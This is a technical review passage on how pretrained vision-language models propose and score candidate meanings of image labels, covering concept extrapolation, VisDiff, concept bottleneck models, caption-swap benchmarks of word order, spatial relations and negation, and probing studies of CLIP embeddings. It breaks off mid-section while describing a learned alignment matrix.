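# Concepts that foundation models represent poorly, and what they leave out of lists of candidate hypotheses

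## How pretrained models are used to list what a label might mean

A classifier is a program that learns to sort images or other inputs from examples that a person has labelled. The labels are rarely enough to determine what the person meant. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, imagine one set of photographs showing wolves on snow and another showing foxes on grass. A classifier could separate the two sets perfectly by animal or by background colour. These rules give different answers for a wolf on grass, and a classifier trained in the usual way may well have learned the colour rule because it is simpler.

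The *intended concept* is what the person who supplied the labels meant by them, here the animal. Writing down several possible meanings before choosing one helps guard against a wrong guess. Researchers now do this with foundation models, which are large models trained once on broad data and reused for many tasks. The model produces a *candidate list*, the set of concepts the system treats as possible meanings of the labels, and a person or another algorithm chooses from it. The method works only if the intended concept is on the list and the system can tell which images that concept applies to. Foundation models are unreliable at both for some kinds of concept, including spatial relations and negation.

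### A second meaning for the same labels

The standard illustration is an apocryphal story in which the Pentagon trains a neural network on photographs of camouflaged tanks and of empty woods. The network sorts them perfectly but does no better than chance on new photographs, because the photographer had photographed all the tanks in one kind of weather and all the woods in another. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, concludes that the events did not happen as told, and suggests that the story grew out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s.

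In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman of Aligned AI, an Oxford company, fine-tuned an image classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The classifier was built on CLIP, a model that compares images with text. It separated the training pictures perfectly, but on unlabelled pictures, where brightness and tanks were less closely correlated, it placed many scenes without a tank at the "tank" end of its ranking. The company's algorithm then used the unlabelled pictures to produce a second classifier, which fitted the original labels equally well but relied on a different feature. To find out which feature each classifier relied on, the researchers looked at the pictures on which the two disagreed most. A single pair of extreme cases was enough to show that the first classifier followed brightness and the second followed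 tanks.

The post shows rows of sorted pictures but gives no accuracy figures or technical detail. A reader who asked for technical detail in the comments was referred to a forthcoming paper. In *CoinRun*, a later paper from the company, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) call its algorithm "proprietary", and Fortune (2023) reported that a patent was pending. The tank experiment therefore demonstrates the problem well but is a weak test of the solution, because readers cannot tell how much the researchers' own knowledge of the answer helped the algorithm find it.

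Armstrong calls what went wrong between the training pictures and the new ones *model splintering*. Features that used to occur together no longer do, so a concept that relied on them no longer has a clear meaning. Franklin and colleagues illustrate this with death. Doctors once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and correlated with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Heart surgery broke the correlation, and an AI police officer still using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. The remedy is *concept extrapolation*, which extends the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues hold that every human concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features and so can splinter. That is a strong claim, but the practical argument requires only that splintering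 is common.

It can be unclear how many meanings of a label a system should consider. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes images of two handwritten zeros, one above the other, labelled "zero", and images of two ones arranged the same way, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would predict the label just as well, so hundreds of rules fit. In Armstrong's account, new data narrow them down. Images with a zero above a one would make the distinction between top and bottom useful, while images with half of one digit swapped would make a different one useful.

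Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* tests this idea. In its labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces the word "SAD", but some of its unlabelled images pair a face with the other word. An algorithm has to return one classifier for expressions and one for words. The company's own method scored 0.925 when only a tenth of the unlabelled images were mismatched. However, the benchmark fixes the number of meanings at two, while ordinary labels don't specify how many meanings to look for. Armstrong grants in the interview that the benchmark's number reflects a human judgement about which features matter.

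Armstrong separates generating candidate meanings from choosing among them, and concentrates on generating them. If someone trains an AI on videos of happy people, the reward function (the rule that scores outcomes) could be "make humans happy" or the degenerate "make videos of happy humans". Armstrong counts it as a success just to have the right reward function among the candidates, because the system can then ask a person which one to follow, or hedge between them.

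An experiment with the platform game CoinRun suggests that a correct candidate can help even before anyone has chosen it. In the training levels, the coin always lay at the far right. Armstrong and colleagues then moved it to random places. An ordinarily trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 percent for a policy that always heads right. Their algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. An agent that hedged by maximising the average of the two got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels. With one bit of human feedback to pick the coin reward, the figure rose to 71.70 percent. The experiment covered only one game and two candidate rewards.

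In all these experiments, the candidates are unnamed classifiers or reward functions, and a person has to work out what they mean from example pictures. Armstrong told Fortune that it might become possible to combine such an algorithm with a language model to describe the objective in words. Other researchers first use pretrained models to write out the possible meanings, then check each one against the images.

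### How CLIP compares an image with a sentence

CLIP or a successor such as SigLIP usually does the checking. These models are *dual encoders*. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), a separate network turns a text into a vector of the same length, and the model compares the two by an inner product. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They gathered the pairs with 500,000 search queries, starting from all words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query.

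Write $f(I)$ for the image encoder's output and $g(T)$ for the text encoder's. CLIP divides each vector by its own length, so that only its direction counts, and takes the inner product:

$$s(I,T) = u \cdot v, \qquad u = \frac{f(I)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert}, \quad v = \frac{g(T)}{\lVert g(T)\rVert}.$$

The inner product of two vectors of length one equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The image's vector here is a *pooled embedding*, a single vector that summarises the whole picture.

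Training is contrastive, which means that the model learns by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. It takes a batch of $N$ pairs, 32,768 in CLIP's case, and computes the similarity of every image to every text in the batch. In the notation of *DiffCLIP* (2025), $S_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$, where $\tau$ is a small number called the temperature. The loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(S_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(S_{ij})},$$

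which is small when the image's own caption scores well above the other 32,767. A matching term makes each text pick out its own image, and the full loss averages the two. The temperature magnifies small gaps. Radford and colleagues allowed it to multiply similarities by at most 100; at that limit, a caption with similarity 0.30 gets $e^{5}$, or about 148 times, the weight of a caption with similarity 0.25.

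Radford and colleagues chose the contrastive objective because it needed less compute. They had first trained a model to write each image's caption, and it learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words the caption contained. Switching that baseline to the contrastive objective made it another four times more efficient. However, the contrastive objective only requires the model to learn enough to tell a caption from the other captions in the batch. A random batch will seldom contain both "a cup to the left of a plate" and "a plate to the left of a cup", so a model can get a very low loss through *bag-of-words matching*, which means scoring a caption by the concepts it mentions and ignoring how they are arranged. Tests with reordered captions show that models do a good deal of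 this.

CLIP is attractive for judging candidate concepts because it needs no new training for each new concept. Anyone can encode a phrase and rank images by their similarity to it.

### From two sets of images to a candidate list

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, built VisDiff, which takes two sets of images, A and B, and returns phrases that are true more often of images in A than of images in B. If A holds the images with a given label and B holds the rest, those phrases are guesses at what the label means.

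1. It draws 20 images at random from each set.
2. BLIP-2, a captioning model, writes a caption for each of the 40 images.
3. GPT-4 reads the two groups of captions and suggests differences between them. The system repeats these steps with fresh samples and pools the suggestions.
4. CLIP scores every suggestion on every image in both full sets, and the system sorts the suggestions by how well they separate A from B.

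The captioning model and the language model together form the *proposer*, the part of a system that suggests candidate concepts. CLIP is the *scorer*, the part that measures how well each candidate fits the images. For each candidate $y$, the scorer computes the cosine similarity $v(x,y)$ for every image $x$ and summarizes the results as the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn image from A scores higher than a randomly drawn image from B, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no separation. VisDiff also discards candidates whose scores do not differ significantly between the two sets.

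The work is split between a proposer and a scorer because no model at the time could process thousands of images at once and reason about them reliably. The proposer works from small samples, and the scorer checks its suggestions against all the images. CLIP is also fast, because it encodes each image only once, however many suggestions there are. When Dunlap and colleagues compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a later attempt to repeat its collection, the top phrase was "photos taken from Instagram". This was plausible because part of ImageNetV2 dates from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly, while ImageNet stops before 2012.

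Each step also narrows what can appear on the list. Captions omit detail, and *CaptionQA* (2025) measured this by comparing how well models answer questions about an image with how well the same questions can be answered from the models' captions. GPT-5 and the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B were about 9 points apart with the image and 32.3 points apart with only the captions, so a model may recognize something in an image but leave it out of the caption. The wording of the prompt also restricts the list. The prompt printed in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, a 2025 paper that used VisDiff as a baseline, requires one concept per line, phrased as a caption that CLIP can take as input, and rejects phrases that begin "more of". CLIP's limits as a scorer thus shape the list before scoring begins.

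*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) keeps the design but replaces the original models. It uses Qwen3-VL, a recent model that accepts many images at once, as the proposer and SigLIP 2 as the scorer. The proposer takes images directly, so they don't need to be captioned first, but it still receives only 20 images from each set in each of three rounds.

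A *concept bottleneck model* builds the candidate list into the classifier. It predicts a list of named concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), write it as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. In their arthritis example, $g$ maps an X-ray to $k$ numbers, one for each concept, such as "bone spurs", and $f$ maps those numbers to the severity of arthritis. A doctor can read the intermediate numbers and correct them. The original design needs expensive concept labels for every training image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a cheaper version from 2023, by Oikarinen and colleagues, in which a language model writes the list of concepts, CLIP similarities replace the human labels, and a linear rule predicts the final label.

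A concept missing from that list can sometimes still influence the prediction, although in principle it should not. Researchers call this leakage. The concept scores are continuous numbers, and they can carry information about things other than the concepts they are named for. The final rule then uses that information, so the model's accuracy may look good while its explanation is wrong.

### Four ways to miss the intended concept

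Suppose a person labels photographs "yes" when the cup is left of the plate and "no" when it is right of the plate, and the candidate list contains only "cup", "plate" and "kitchen". Every photograph contains a cup and a plate, so with a perfect scorer, "cup" and "plate" each get an AUROC of 0.5. If 80 percent of the "yes" photographs and 20 percent of the "no" photographs show a kitchen, "kitchen" gets 0.80 and ranks first. The user can't tell from the ranking that the right answer is missing, and at least four faults could have kept it from ranking first.

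The intended concept may be *absent* from the representation. Suppose that mirroring a photograph reverses its label but leaves the objects in it the same. If the encoder gives the photograph and its mirror image the same vector, any scorer that uses only that vector will give both the same answer.

A concept may be *entangled* with another, so that their signals cannot be separated. For example, the vector might change in the same way when the cup moves to the left of the plate as when the cup is anywhere in the left half of the picture. A photograph with both objects at the left edge, but the plate to the left of the cup, would then be mistaken for a "yes". Entanglement differs from the tank example, where the correlation was in the training pictures and a classifier could distinguish tanks from brightness once the pictures varied.

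An *unread* concept is present in the representation, but the scorer in use cannot pick it up. A *probe*, which is a small classifier trained on frozen embeddings, might sort the cup photographs almost perfectly while CLIP's similarity score fails. This happens if the text encoder gives "the cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" nearly the same vector. For text vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ and any image vector $u$ of length one,

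$$|u \cdot v_1 - u \cdot v_2| \le \lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert,$$

so two sentences whose vectors almost coincide get almost the same score on every image, however good the image encoder is.

Finally, a concept may be *unproposed*, meaning that the model could recognise it if asked but does not put it on the list. A language model given forty captions that all read "a cup and a plate on a table" has no reason to suggest a spatial relation. Sampling can also keep a concept off the list. Truetsch and colleagues point out that only 42 of the 784,444 vehicle annotations in nuImages, a driving dataset, are ambulances. A random sample of sixty vehicles would include an ambulance about once in 300 draws, so even a proposer that always recognised ambulances would hardly ever see one.

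| Fault | Sign of it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Even flexible probes fail on the embedding | A different encoder, or features from before pooling |
| Entangled | A probe works until the other concept varies on its own | Training an encoder on images where the two vary separately |
| Unread | A probe works and the similarity score does not | A different scorer, such as the probe or a model that answers questions about images |
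| Unproposed | The concept ranks high once a person adds it to the list | Better captions, more samples, another prompt, or suggestions from people |

To find the right answer, a method must both put it on the list and score it above the others, so improving one step does not make up for a failure in the other. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted VisDiff to chest X-rays and replaced its parts one at a time, testing each version on 57 pairs of image sets with differences that radiologists had checked. A full match scored 1 and a partial match 0.5. The original VisDiff averaged 0.29 when the right answer could appear anywhere on its list, and 0.02 when it had to come first. A captioning model trained on chest X-rays raised the anywhere score to 0.78, but the first-place score only to 0.10. Most of the right answers were now on the list, but the scorer rarely ranked them first.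 Replacing the scorer, CLIP, with a dual encoder trained on chest X-rays raised the first-place score to 0.29 and left the anywhere score at 0.78.

The new captioner fixed a failure to propose the relevant hypotheses. It is harder to tell what the new scorer fixed, because replacing CLIP changes both what the image vectors contain and how the system extracts information from them. The findings could have been missing from CLIP's vectors, entangled with other information, or present but not extracted. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a probe on CLIP's own vectors.

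## Caption-swap tests of word order, attributes and spatial relations

Much of the evidence that CLIP-style models miss certain concepts comes from one kind of test. A researcher takes an image and writes two captions that arrange the same words differently, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The model scores both captions against the image, and the higher score counts as its choice. Random guessing is right 50 percent of the time, and bag-of-words matching does no better because both captions contain the same words. Other versions swap the attributes of two objects, replace a relation with its opposite, or add a "not".

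If CLIP cannot distinguish "the cup is left of the plate" from its reverse, adding the correct phrase to a list of candidates will not help much, because the phrase's rank will depend on something other than where the cup is.

### The first benchmarks

Thrush and colleagues built Winoground (2022) from 400 items, each with two images and two captions. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of image $i$ to caption $j$, where image 1 belongs with caption 1 and image 2 with caption 2. A model earns the text score on an item if it picks the right caption for each image, and the image score if it picks the right image for each caption:

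$$\text{text: } s_{11}>s_{12} \text{ and } s_{22}>s_{21}; \qquad \text{image: } s_{11}>s_{21} \text{ and } s_{22}>s_{12}.$$

A model earns the group score if it earns both the text score and the image score. A model that assigned similarities at random would earn the text score a quarter of the time, the image score a quarter of the time, and the group score a sixth of the time. The group score requires both matching pairs to outrank both mismatched pairs, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings.

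A model that ignores word order does worse than random guessing on the image score. It gives an image the same similarity to both captions, so it picks the same image for both, and one of the two choices is always wrong. The image score is closer than the text score to how systems like VisDiff use CLIP, which is to rank many images against a single phrase. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, summarise the Winoground results as only slightly above chance for CLIP-style models.

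Winoground's 400 items mix relations with pragmatics and world knowledge, so it is hard to tell which kind of arrangement a model gets wrong. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, therefore built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark of more than 50,000 items. They took photographs from Visual Genome, a collection annotated with objects, attributes and relations, cropped each to the smallest box containing the two relevant objects, and paired the true caption with a swapped one. The relation test has 23,937 items covering 48 relations. The attribute test has 28,748 items, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" versus "the open cat and the crouched door".

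CLIP chose the right attribute caption 62 percent of the time. BLIP, X-VLM and Flava, three other image-text models of the period, got 88, 87 and 73 percent. Relations were harder for most of them. Averaged over relations, CLIP got 56 percent on spatial ones and 61 percent on verbs, while BLIP got 66 and 56 percent. Flava got 25 percent on the relation test. A model that ignored word order would get about 50 percent, so Flava must have responded to word order and usually scored the wrong order higher.

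What's Up (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) focuses on prepositions. Its main set offers four descriptions of where one object is relative to another, so guessing gets 25 percent. The best model at its release, a version of X-VLM, reached 60.4 percent, according to the benchmark comparison in *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026). *Lost in Space?* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists an estimated 100 percent for people and 37.6 percent for BLIP-2, the captioning model in VisDiff's proposer, when it scores image-caption matches.

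### Why training might not teach word order

These failures went unnoticed for a while because the same models did well on retrieval, the standard test, in which a model has to find an image's caption among thousands of others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how much retrieval depends on word order and image layout. When they shuffled the words in the captions of two standard datasets, so that "the horse is eating the grass" might become "eating the grass is horse the", most models lost little accuracy. The same was true when the researchers left the captions alone and instead cut each image into nine patches and shuffled the patches.

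Contrastive training sets the same task within a batch, so these results support the earlier argument that a model can get a low loss without learning word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether this had happened in training by changing the batches. They fine-tuned CLIP with a reordered version of each caption as an extra wrong answer and put very similar images in the same batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, did much better on ARO. Later work with a stricter control shows that a good part of this improvement did not come from using information in the images.

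### Negation

Vision-language models also have trouble with negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for "a plain blue shirt with no logos", for which CLIP may well return shirts with logos. Captions on the internet seldom mention what a picture lacks, so contrastive training also does little to make a model sensitive to words like "not".

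Such searches are hard to score because many photographs may fit the same caption. NegBench, a benchmark of negated captions for 5,000 photographs, counts only one photograph as the right answer to each caption. Any others that fit "the kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight" equally well are counted as errors. On this measure, CLIP's first result was right 24 percent of the time and NegCLIP's 37 percent.

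Sammani and colleagues replaced the fixed answers with a judge, the multimodal model Qwen3-VL-32B. The judge first checked whether the retrieved image matched the rest of the query, and then whether the negated object was missing from it. CLIP's first result passed the scene check for 47.2 percent of queries and both checks for 40.3 percent, so 85 percent of the images that matched the scene also respected the negation. A model that ignored negation could also reach a high ratio, because most photographs of a skate park, for example, contain no handbag. NegCLIP passed the scene check for 62.0 percent of queries and both checks for 53.1 percent, a ratio of 86 percent. Its higher score therefore reflects better scene matching and almost no improvement on negation.

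The text encoder's internal vectors do carry information about whether a caption contains a negation. Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate 4,000 captions in varied wording, then trained a linear classifier on these vectors to tell the negated captions from the originals. By the fourth layer, the classifier was right at least 99 percent of the time for all three sizes of CLIP they tried. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the classifier only needs to detect a word like "no" or "without" and does not have to identify which object it applies to. However, CLIP's ordinary score had not made full use of this information in retrieval. When the researchers pushed the text vectors in the direction the classifier found, the share of first results that passed both checks rose from 44.9 to 54.3 percent on a set of 900 short negated queries. Fine-tuning CLIP on 12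 million image-text pairs with negations had achieved 53.1 percent.

Models that process images and text together can also misread negation. Tumu, Shinde and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models to draw a box around an object that matched a description, such as a blanket that is neither green nor on the bed. They then examined the negated descriptions on which every model had failed, and found that the models had misread the negation in some of them. Because they examined only failures, their analysis gives no error rate.

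### Sensitivity to rewording

Tran and Rossetto found that CLIP, despite paying too little attention to word order, gives different search results when a query is reworded without changing its meaning. They took 190 queries from a video-search competition, ranked about a million video frames for each with seven CLIP-type models, and repeated the search after small edits to the query. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the top results a great deal, and even a full stop at the end of a query altered the ranking. Shuffling a list of keywords changed the top results less than cutting a sentence down to its keywords or nouns did.

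Two phrases for the same concept can get quite different scores. When a language model writes the candidates, the intended concept may therefore rank low because the model happened to choose a low-scoring synonym. Averaging the scores of several phrasings of each candidate would help guard against this and take little extra compute.

One of the seven models used Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, as its text encoder. It handled paraphrases somewhat better than the others did, but its results on keyword queries were consistently bad. All the edits were meant to preserve meaning, so the experiment does not show whether a language model's text vectors are better than CLIP's at separating "the dog chases the cat" from "the cat chases the dog", or a sentence from its negation. A better text encoder would solve only part of the problem, because the image's vector must still align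 with the difference between the two sentences' vectors.

### Right answers without the right image

A serious weakness of caption-swap tests is that a model can reject an implausible caption without using the image. "The grass is eating the horse," for example, is false of practically every photograph. Hsieh and colleagues made this criticism in 2023 when they introduced SugarCrepe, a benchmark with more carefully written wrong captions. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues, 2025) lists ARO's relation test and VALSE, another caption benchmark, among those that a language model can largely solve without images.

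Li, Du and colleagues quantified this criticism in *Readout Blindness* (October 2026). They replaced the image in every item with an unrelated image from the same benchmark and left the captions and the "right" answers unchanged. A model that relies on the image should fall to chance. To measure how much the correct image helped, they subtracted the model's accuracy with the wrong image from its accuracy with the right one, and called the difference grounded gain. The table gives their results for three tests: VALSE's "actant swap", which exchanges who acts and who is acted on, and the verb and left/right tests from ARO. SigLIP 2 is a newer dual encoder, and LLaVA-1.5 is a language model that takes image features as input.

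| Test | Model | Right image (%) | Wrong image (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALSE actant swap | CLIP | 72.7 | 41.3 | +31.4 |
| | SigLIP 2 | 62.1 | 28.4 | +33.7 |
| | NegCLIP | 85.1 | 62.8 | +22.3 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 93.3 | 88.5 | +4.8 |
| ARO verbs | CLIP | 67.7 | 65.2 | +2.5 |
| | SigLIP 2 | 50.3 | 30.2 | +20.1 |
| | NegCLIP | 92.9 | 84.8 | +8.1 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 99.3 | 98.0 | +1.2 |
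| ARO left/right | CLIP | 49.6 | 49.7 | −0.1 |
| | SigLIP 2 | 50.0 | 50.5 | −0.6 |
| | NegCLIP | 50.3 | 49.7 | +0.6 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 65.8 | 49.4 | +16.4 |

LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.3 percent on the VALSE test with the right image and 88.5 percent with a wrong one, so its high accuracy is little evidence of whether it can see who is doing what. The small gain from the right image doesn't show that the model can't, because the largest possible gain was 11.5 points and LLaVA-1.5 gained 4.8.

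Accuracy can also understate how much a model uses the image. On ARO verbs, SigLIP 2 scored 50.3 percent, which looks like guessing. With the wrong images it scored only 30.2 percent, because the wording alone drew it towards the wrong caption. The right image raised its accuracy by 20 points, which was only enough to offset that bias. CLIP's gain of 31.4 points on VALSE likewise shows that "bag of words" is too strong a description, since its score depends partly on who is doing what to whom, at least in those pictures.

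NegCLIP's fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on ARO verbs by about 25 points, but it also raised accuracy by nearly 20 points in the control, where the images were unrelated to the captions. The training always treated reordered captions as wrong, so NegCLIP probably learned in part to recognize them from the text alone.

The left/right pairs do not have this problem, because a cup is as likely to be on the left of a plate as on the right. With unrelated images, every model in the table scored close to 50 percent. With the matching images, CLIP still scored only 49.6 percent on 3,918 items. Chance variation would typically move a result on that many items by less than one point. SigLIP 2, a newer dual encoder, and NegCLIP, which was fine-tuned on reordered captions, did no better, and this is the clearest failure that caption-swap tests have found.

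### Models that process image and text together

Multimodal language models such as GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL feed image features into a language model, which can then relate parts of the image to the words of a question. The best of them make very few errors on the older spatial tests. Deng and colleagues reported in January 2026 that GPT-5 scored 99.5 percent and Qwen3-VL-32B 99.4 percent on the main What's Up set, while the older GPT-4o scored 72.8 percent. On two companion sets of everyday photographs, GPT-5 scored 96.8 and 97.9 percent, within about a point of the estimates for people.

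What's Up has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen some of it in training. Deng and colleagues also labelled new questions about the relative position of two objects in indoor scenes, each with six possible answers. GPT-5 answered 87.0 percent correctly and Qwen3-VL-32B 76.0 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. These models can therefore judge spatial relations, but less reliably than their What's Up scores suggest.

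The way a model gives its answer can affect its score as much as the choice of model. On a four-choice part of What's Up, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B was right 67.9 percent of the time when they compared the probabilities it assigned to the candidate answers, and 99.4 percent of the time when they let it reply in chat. On ARO's left/right pairs, the figures were 74.8 and 89.7 percent. Someone who replaces CLIP with a multimodal model as the scorer would therefore lose much of the model's ability by using its probabilities, even though they are convenient for ranking.

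Hoehing and colleagues found a similar effect on RocketScience, a set of 482 new image-text pairs modeled on Winoground. Both images in a pair contain the same objects. GPT-4o had a group score of 0.19 when it answered at once and 0.51 when prompted to reason first. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 0.89, close to the human score of 0.95, while NegCLIP scored 0.01. GPT-4o could usually locate the objects but failed to use their locations to choose a caption. When asked for the coordinates of the two objects, it placed them in the correct left-right arrangement more than 90 percent of the time, but its group score on the left/right items without reasoning was 0.08.

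Some of the low scores on RocketScience are hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 0.00, although a smaller model from the same family scored 92.9 percent on What's Up. The correct answer is "first" for two of the four questions about each pair and "second" for the other two, so a model that tends to answer "first" can score zero even if it processes the images well. The 0.17 that Hoehing and colleagues give as chance also fits random similarity scores better than chat replies. Four independent guesses would all be right one time in sixteen, or 0.06, so GPT-4o's 0.19 is somewhat better than guessing.

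Models still score well below people on harder questions. Wasi and colleagues wrote 1,400 questions about cluttered real scenes, with an average of 21 objects per image, covering topics that included occlusion, navigation and three-dimensional shape. The best model they tested, InternVL3.5-72B, answered 54.9 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 87.6 percent for people. On the questions about relative position, which are closest to a caption swap, it scored 66.0 percent and people scored 91.5 percent. Prompting models to reason step by step usually did not help and often reduced accuracy, which suggests that many errors on this set came from misreading the image. The same models may do quite well on a left/right question about two clearly visible objects.

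Models are also weak at comparing two views of a scene. Deng and colleagues showed models two photographs of the same object and asked which of two descriptions matched the camera's movement between them. GPT-5 scored 0.66 on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 0.50, and people scored 0.91. When they swapped the order of the photographs, which reverses the correct answer, GPT-5 reversed its answer only 59.7 percent of the time. A proposer that compares two groups of images, as in VisDiff, may face a related difficulty, though it has to find what a group has in common rather than work out geometry.

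The most recent of these comparisons, *SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, October 2026), tests models on a selection of 899 long questions about how objects in a photograph are arranged, nearly all with yes-or-no answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 79.9 percent right and GPT-5.4 got 72.2 percent. About 63 percent of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always said yes would score only about nine points below GPT-5.4. The researchers took the answers from human annotations of the photographs, which they acknowledge may contain errors, and these could lower every model's score. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether the reasoning behind each model's answers agreed with the annotated scene. It rated the reasoning as poorly grounded for 39 percent of its own correct answers. Its ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters, though about as well as the raters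 agreed with each other. A second judge, GPT-5.6, was stricter but ranked the models in a similar order.

Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores are best treated as a lower bound on what the best models can now do. Even these scores show that the general claim that foundation models cannot tell left from right is out of date. The claim remains true of the similarity scores of the dual encoders tested, and many systems still use dual encoders because they need little computation. A dual encoder can score 100 candidates on 10,000 images with 10,100 encodings and a million inner products, while a multimodal model that judges each candidate on each image separately has to run a million times.

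### What a wrong choice leaves open

A score of 50 percent on left/right pairs shows that CLIP's output does not follow the relation, but it does not show why. Suppose that an image with the cup on the left has the vector $a + \delta e$ and its mirror image has $a - \delta e$, where $a$ holds everything the two images share and $e$ is the direction in which they differ. Let the two captions be $b + \eta f$ for "left" and $b - \eta f$ for "right". The "left" caption's lead over the "right" caption is then

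$$2\eta\,(a \cdot f + \delta\, e \cdot f) \quad \text{for the first image, and} \quad 2\eta\,(a \cdot f - \delta\, e \cdot f) \quad \text{for its mirror image.}$$

The term $a \cdot f$ is the same for both images and only creates a constant preference for one caption. The term $\delta\, e \cdot f$ differs between the images, so the model needs it to choose the right caption for each. This term is zero if $\delta = 0$, meaning that the image vector does not record the side and the concept is absent. It is also zero if $e$ and $f$ are perpendicular, in which case both encoders record the side but in unrelated directions, so the concept is unread. Even when the term isn't zero, the model picks the same caption for both images if $a \cdot f$ is larger in magnitude. The whole lead is zero if $\eta = 0$, because the text encoder then gives both captions the same vector.

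Li and colleagues ruled out the last of these explanations. Exchanging the two nouns moved CLIP's caption vector by a median distance of 0.225, and no pair of captions had identical vectors or tied scores. The distance was about the same whether or not CLIP chose correctly. The text encoder therefore encodes the swap, so the fault must lie in what the image vector contains or in how it aligns with the caption vector. These two faults need different fixes, and telling them apart requires examining the image features, because more caption tests can't do it. Li and colleagues recovered the correct direction from the image features for 90 percent of the same pairs by comparing the positions of the patches that matched each noun.

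## Probing studies of what embeddings retain

A caption test shows which caption a model scores higher, but a concept can be in the image vector without affecting those scores. A probe trained on the frozen vectors can detect such a concept. If linear and more flexible probes all fail, the concept is probably absent, although a better probe might find it.

A probe's success can be misleading because the probe may rely on a shortcut. If every red object in the training images is on the right, a probe for "red" may detect only position. A property that a probe can decode may also have no effect on what the model does. The probe learns from labels which direction in the vector space to use, while the similarity score can use only the directions given by captions.

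Untrained networks keep a good deal of information about their input, so a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained probes on encoders with random weights to identify the combinations of attributes in a scene. The probes' accuracy was 0.60 for text and 0.71 for images, compared with 1.00 and 0.96 for probes on CLIP.

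### Which colour belongs to which object

In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used probes to study binding. For each image of two objects, CLIP had to choose between two captions that differed only in which attribute went with which object. It chose correctly 56 percent of the time on CLEVR, a set of rendered coloured shapes, and 51 percent on PUG:SPAR, a set of rendered animals. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's attribute depends on which side it stands on, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. The researchers made PUG:SPARE, a version without this shortcut, and CLIP scored 50 percent on it.

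They then trained a linear probe for each kind of object to predict its colour or other attribute, once from image vectors and once from caption vectors. Each pairing, such as "red cube", appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the probes could not rely on memorised pairings. The probes were right 95 to 99 percent of the time on images and 99 to 100 percent on captions.

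In a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, a probe that knew both colours but not which object had which would be right half the time. The 12 percent expected from guessing among eight attributes is therefore too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues made a stricter control by training encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes still reached 0.66 on these encoders' image vectors and 0.85 on their text vectors, so the encoders had kept some binding information that their training did not require. CLIP's 0.96 on images is well above its control, but its near-perfect result on text is weaker evidence of what CLIP learned, because the control came much closer.

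A search task gave further evidence for images. The researchers filled scenes with green spheres and red cubes, then added a single red sphere to half of them. The red sphere introduced no new colour or shape, but a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors detected it more than 80 percent of the time in scenes with up to 35 objects. Detection based on CLIP's similarity to captions stayed at chance. However, probes for individual objects did worse in crowded scenes, with scores falling from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many.

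If both encoders record the binding in different directions, rotating or stretching one set of vectors might line them up. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and learned a matrix $A$ that transforms the text vector before the comparison:

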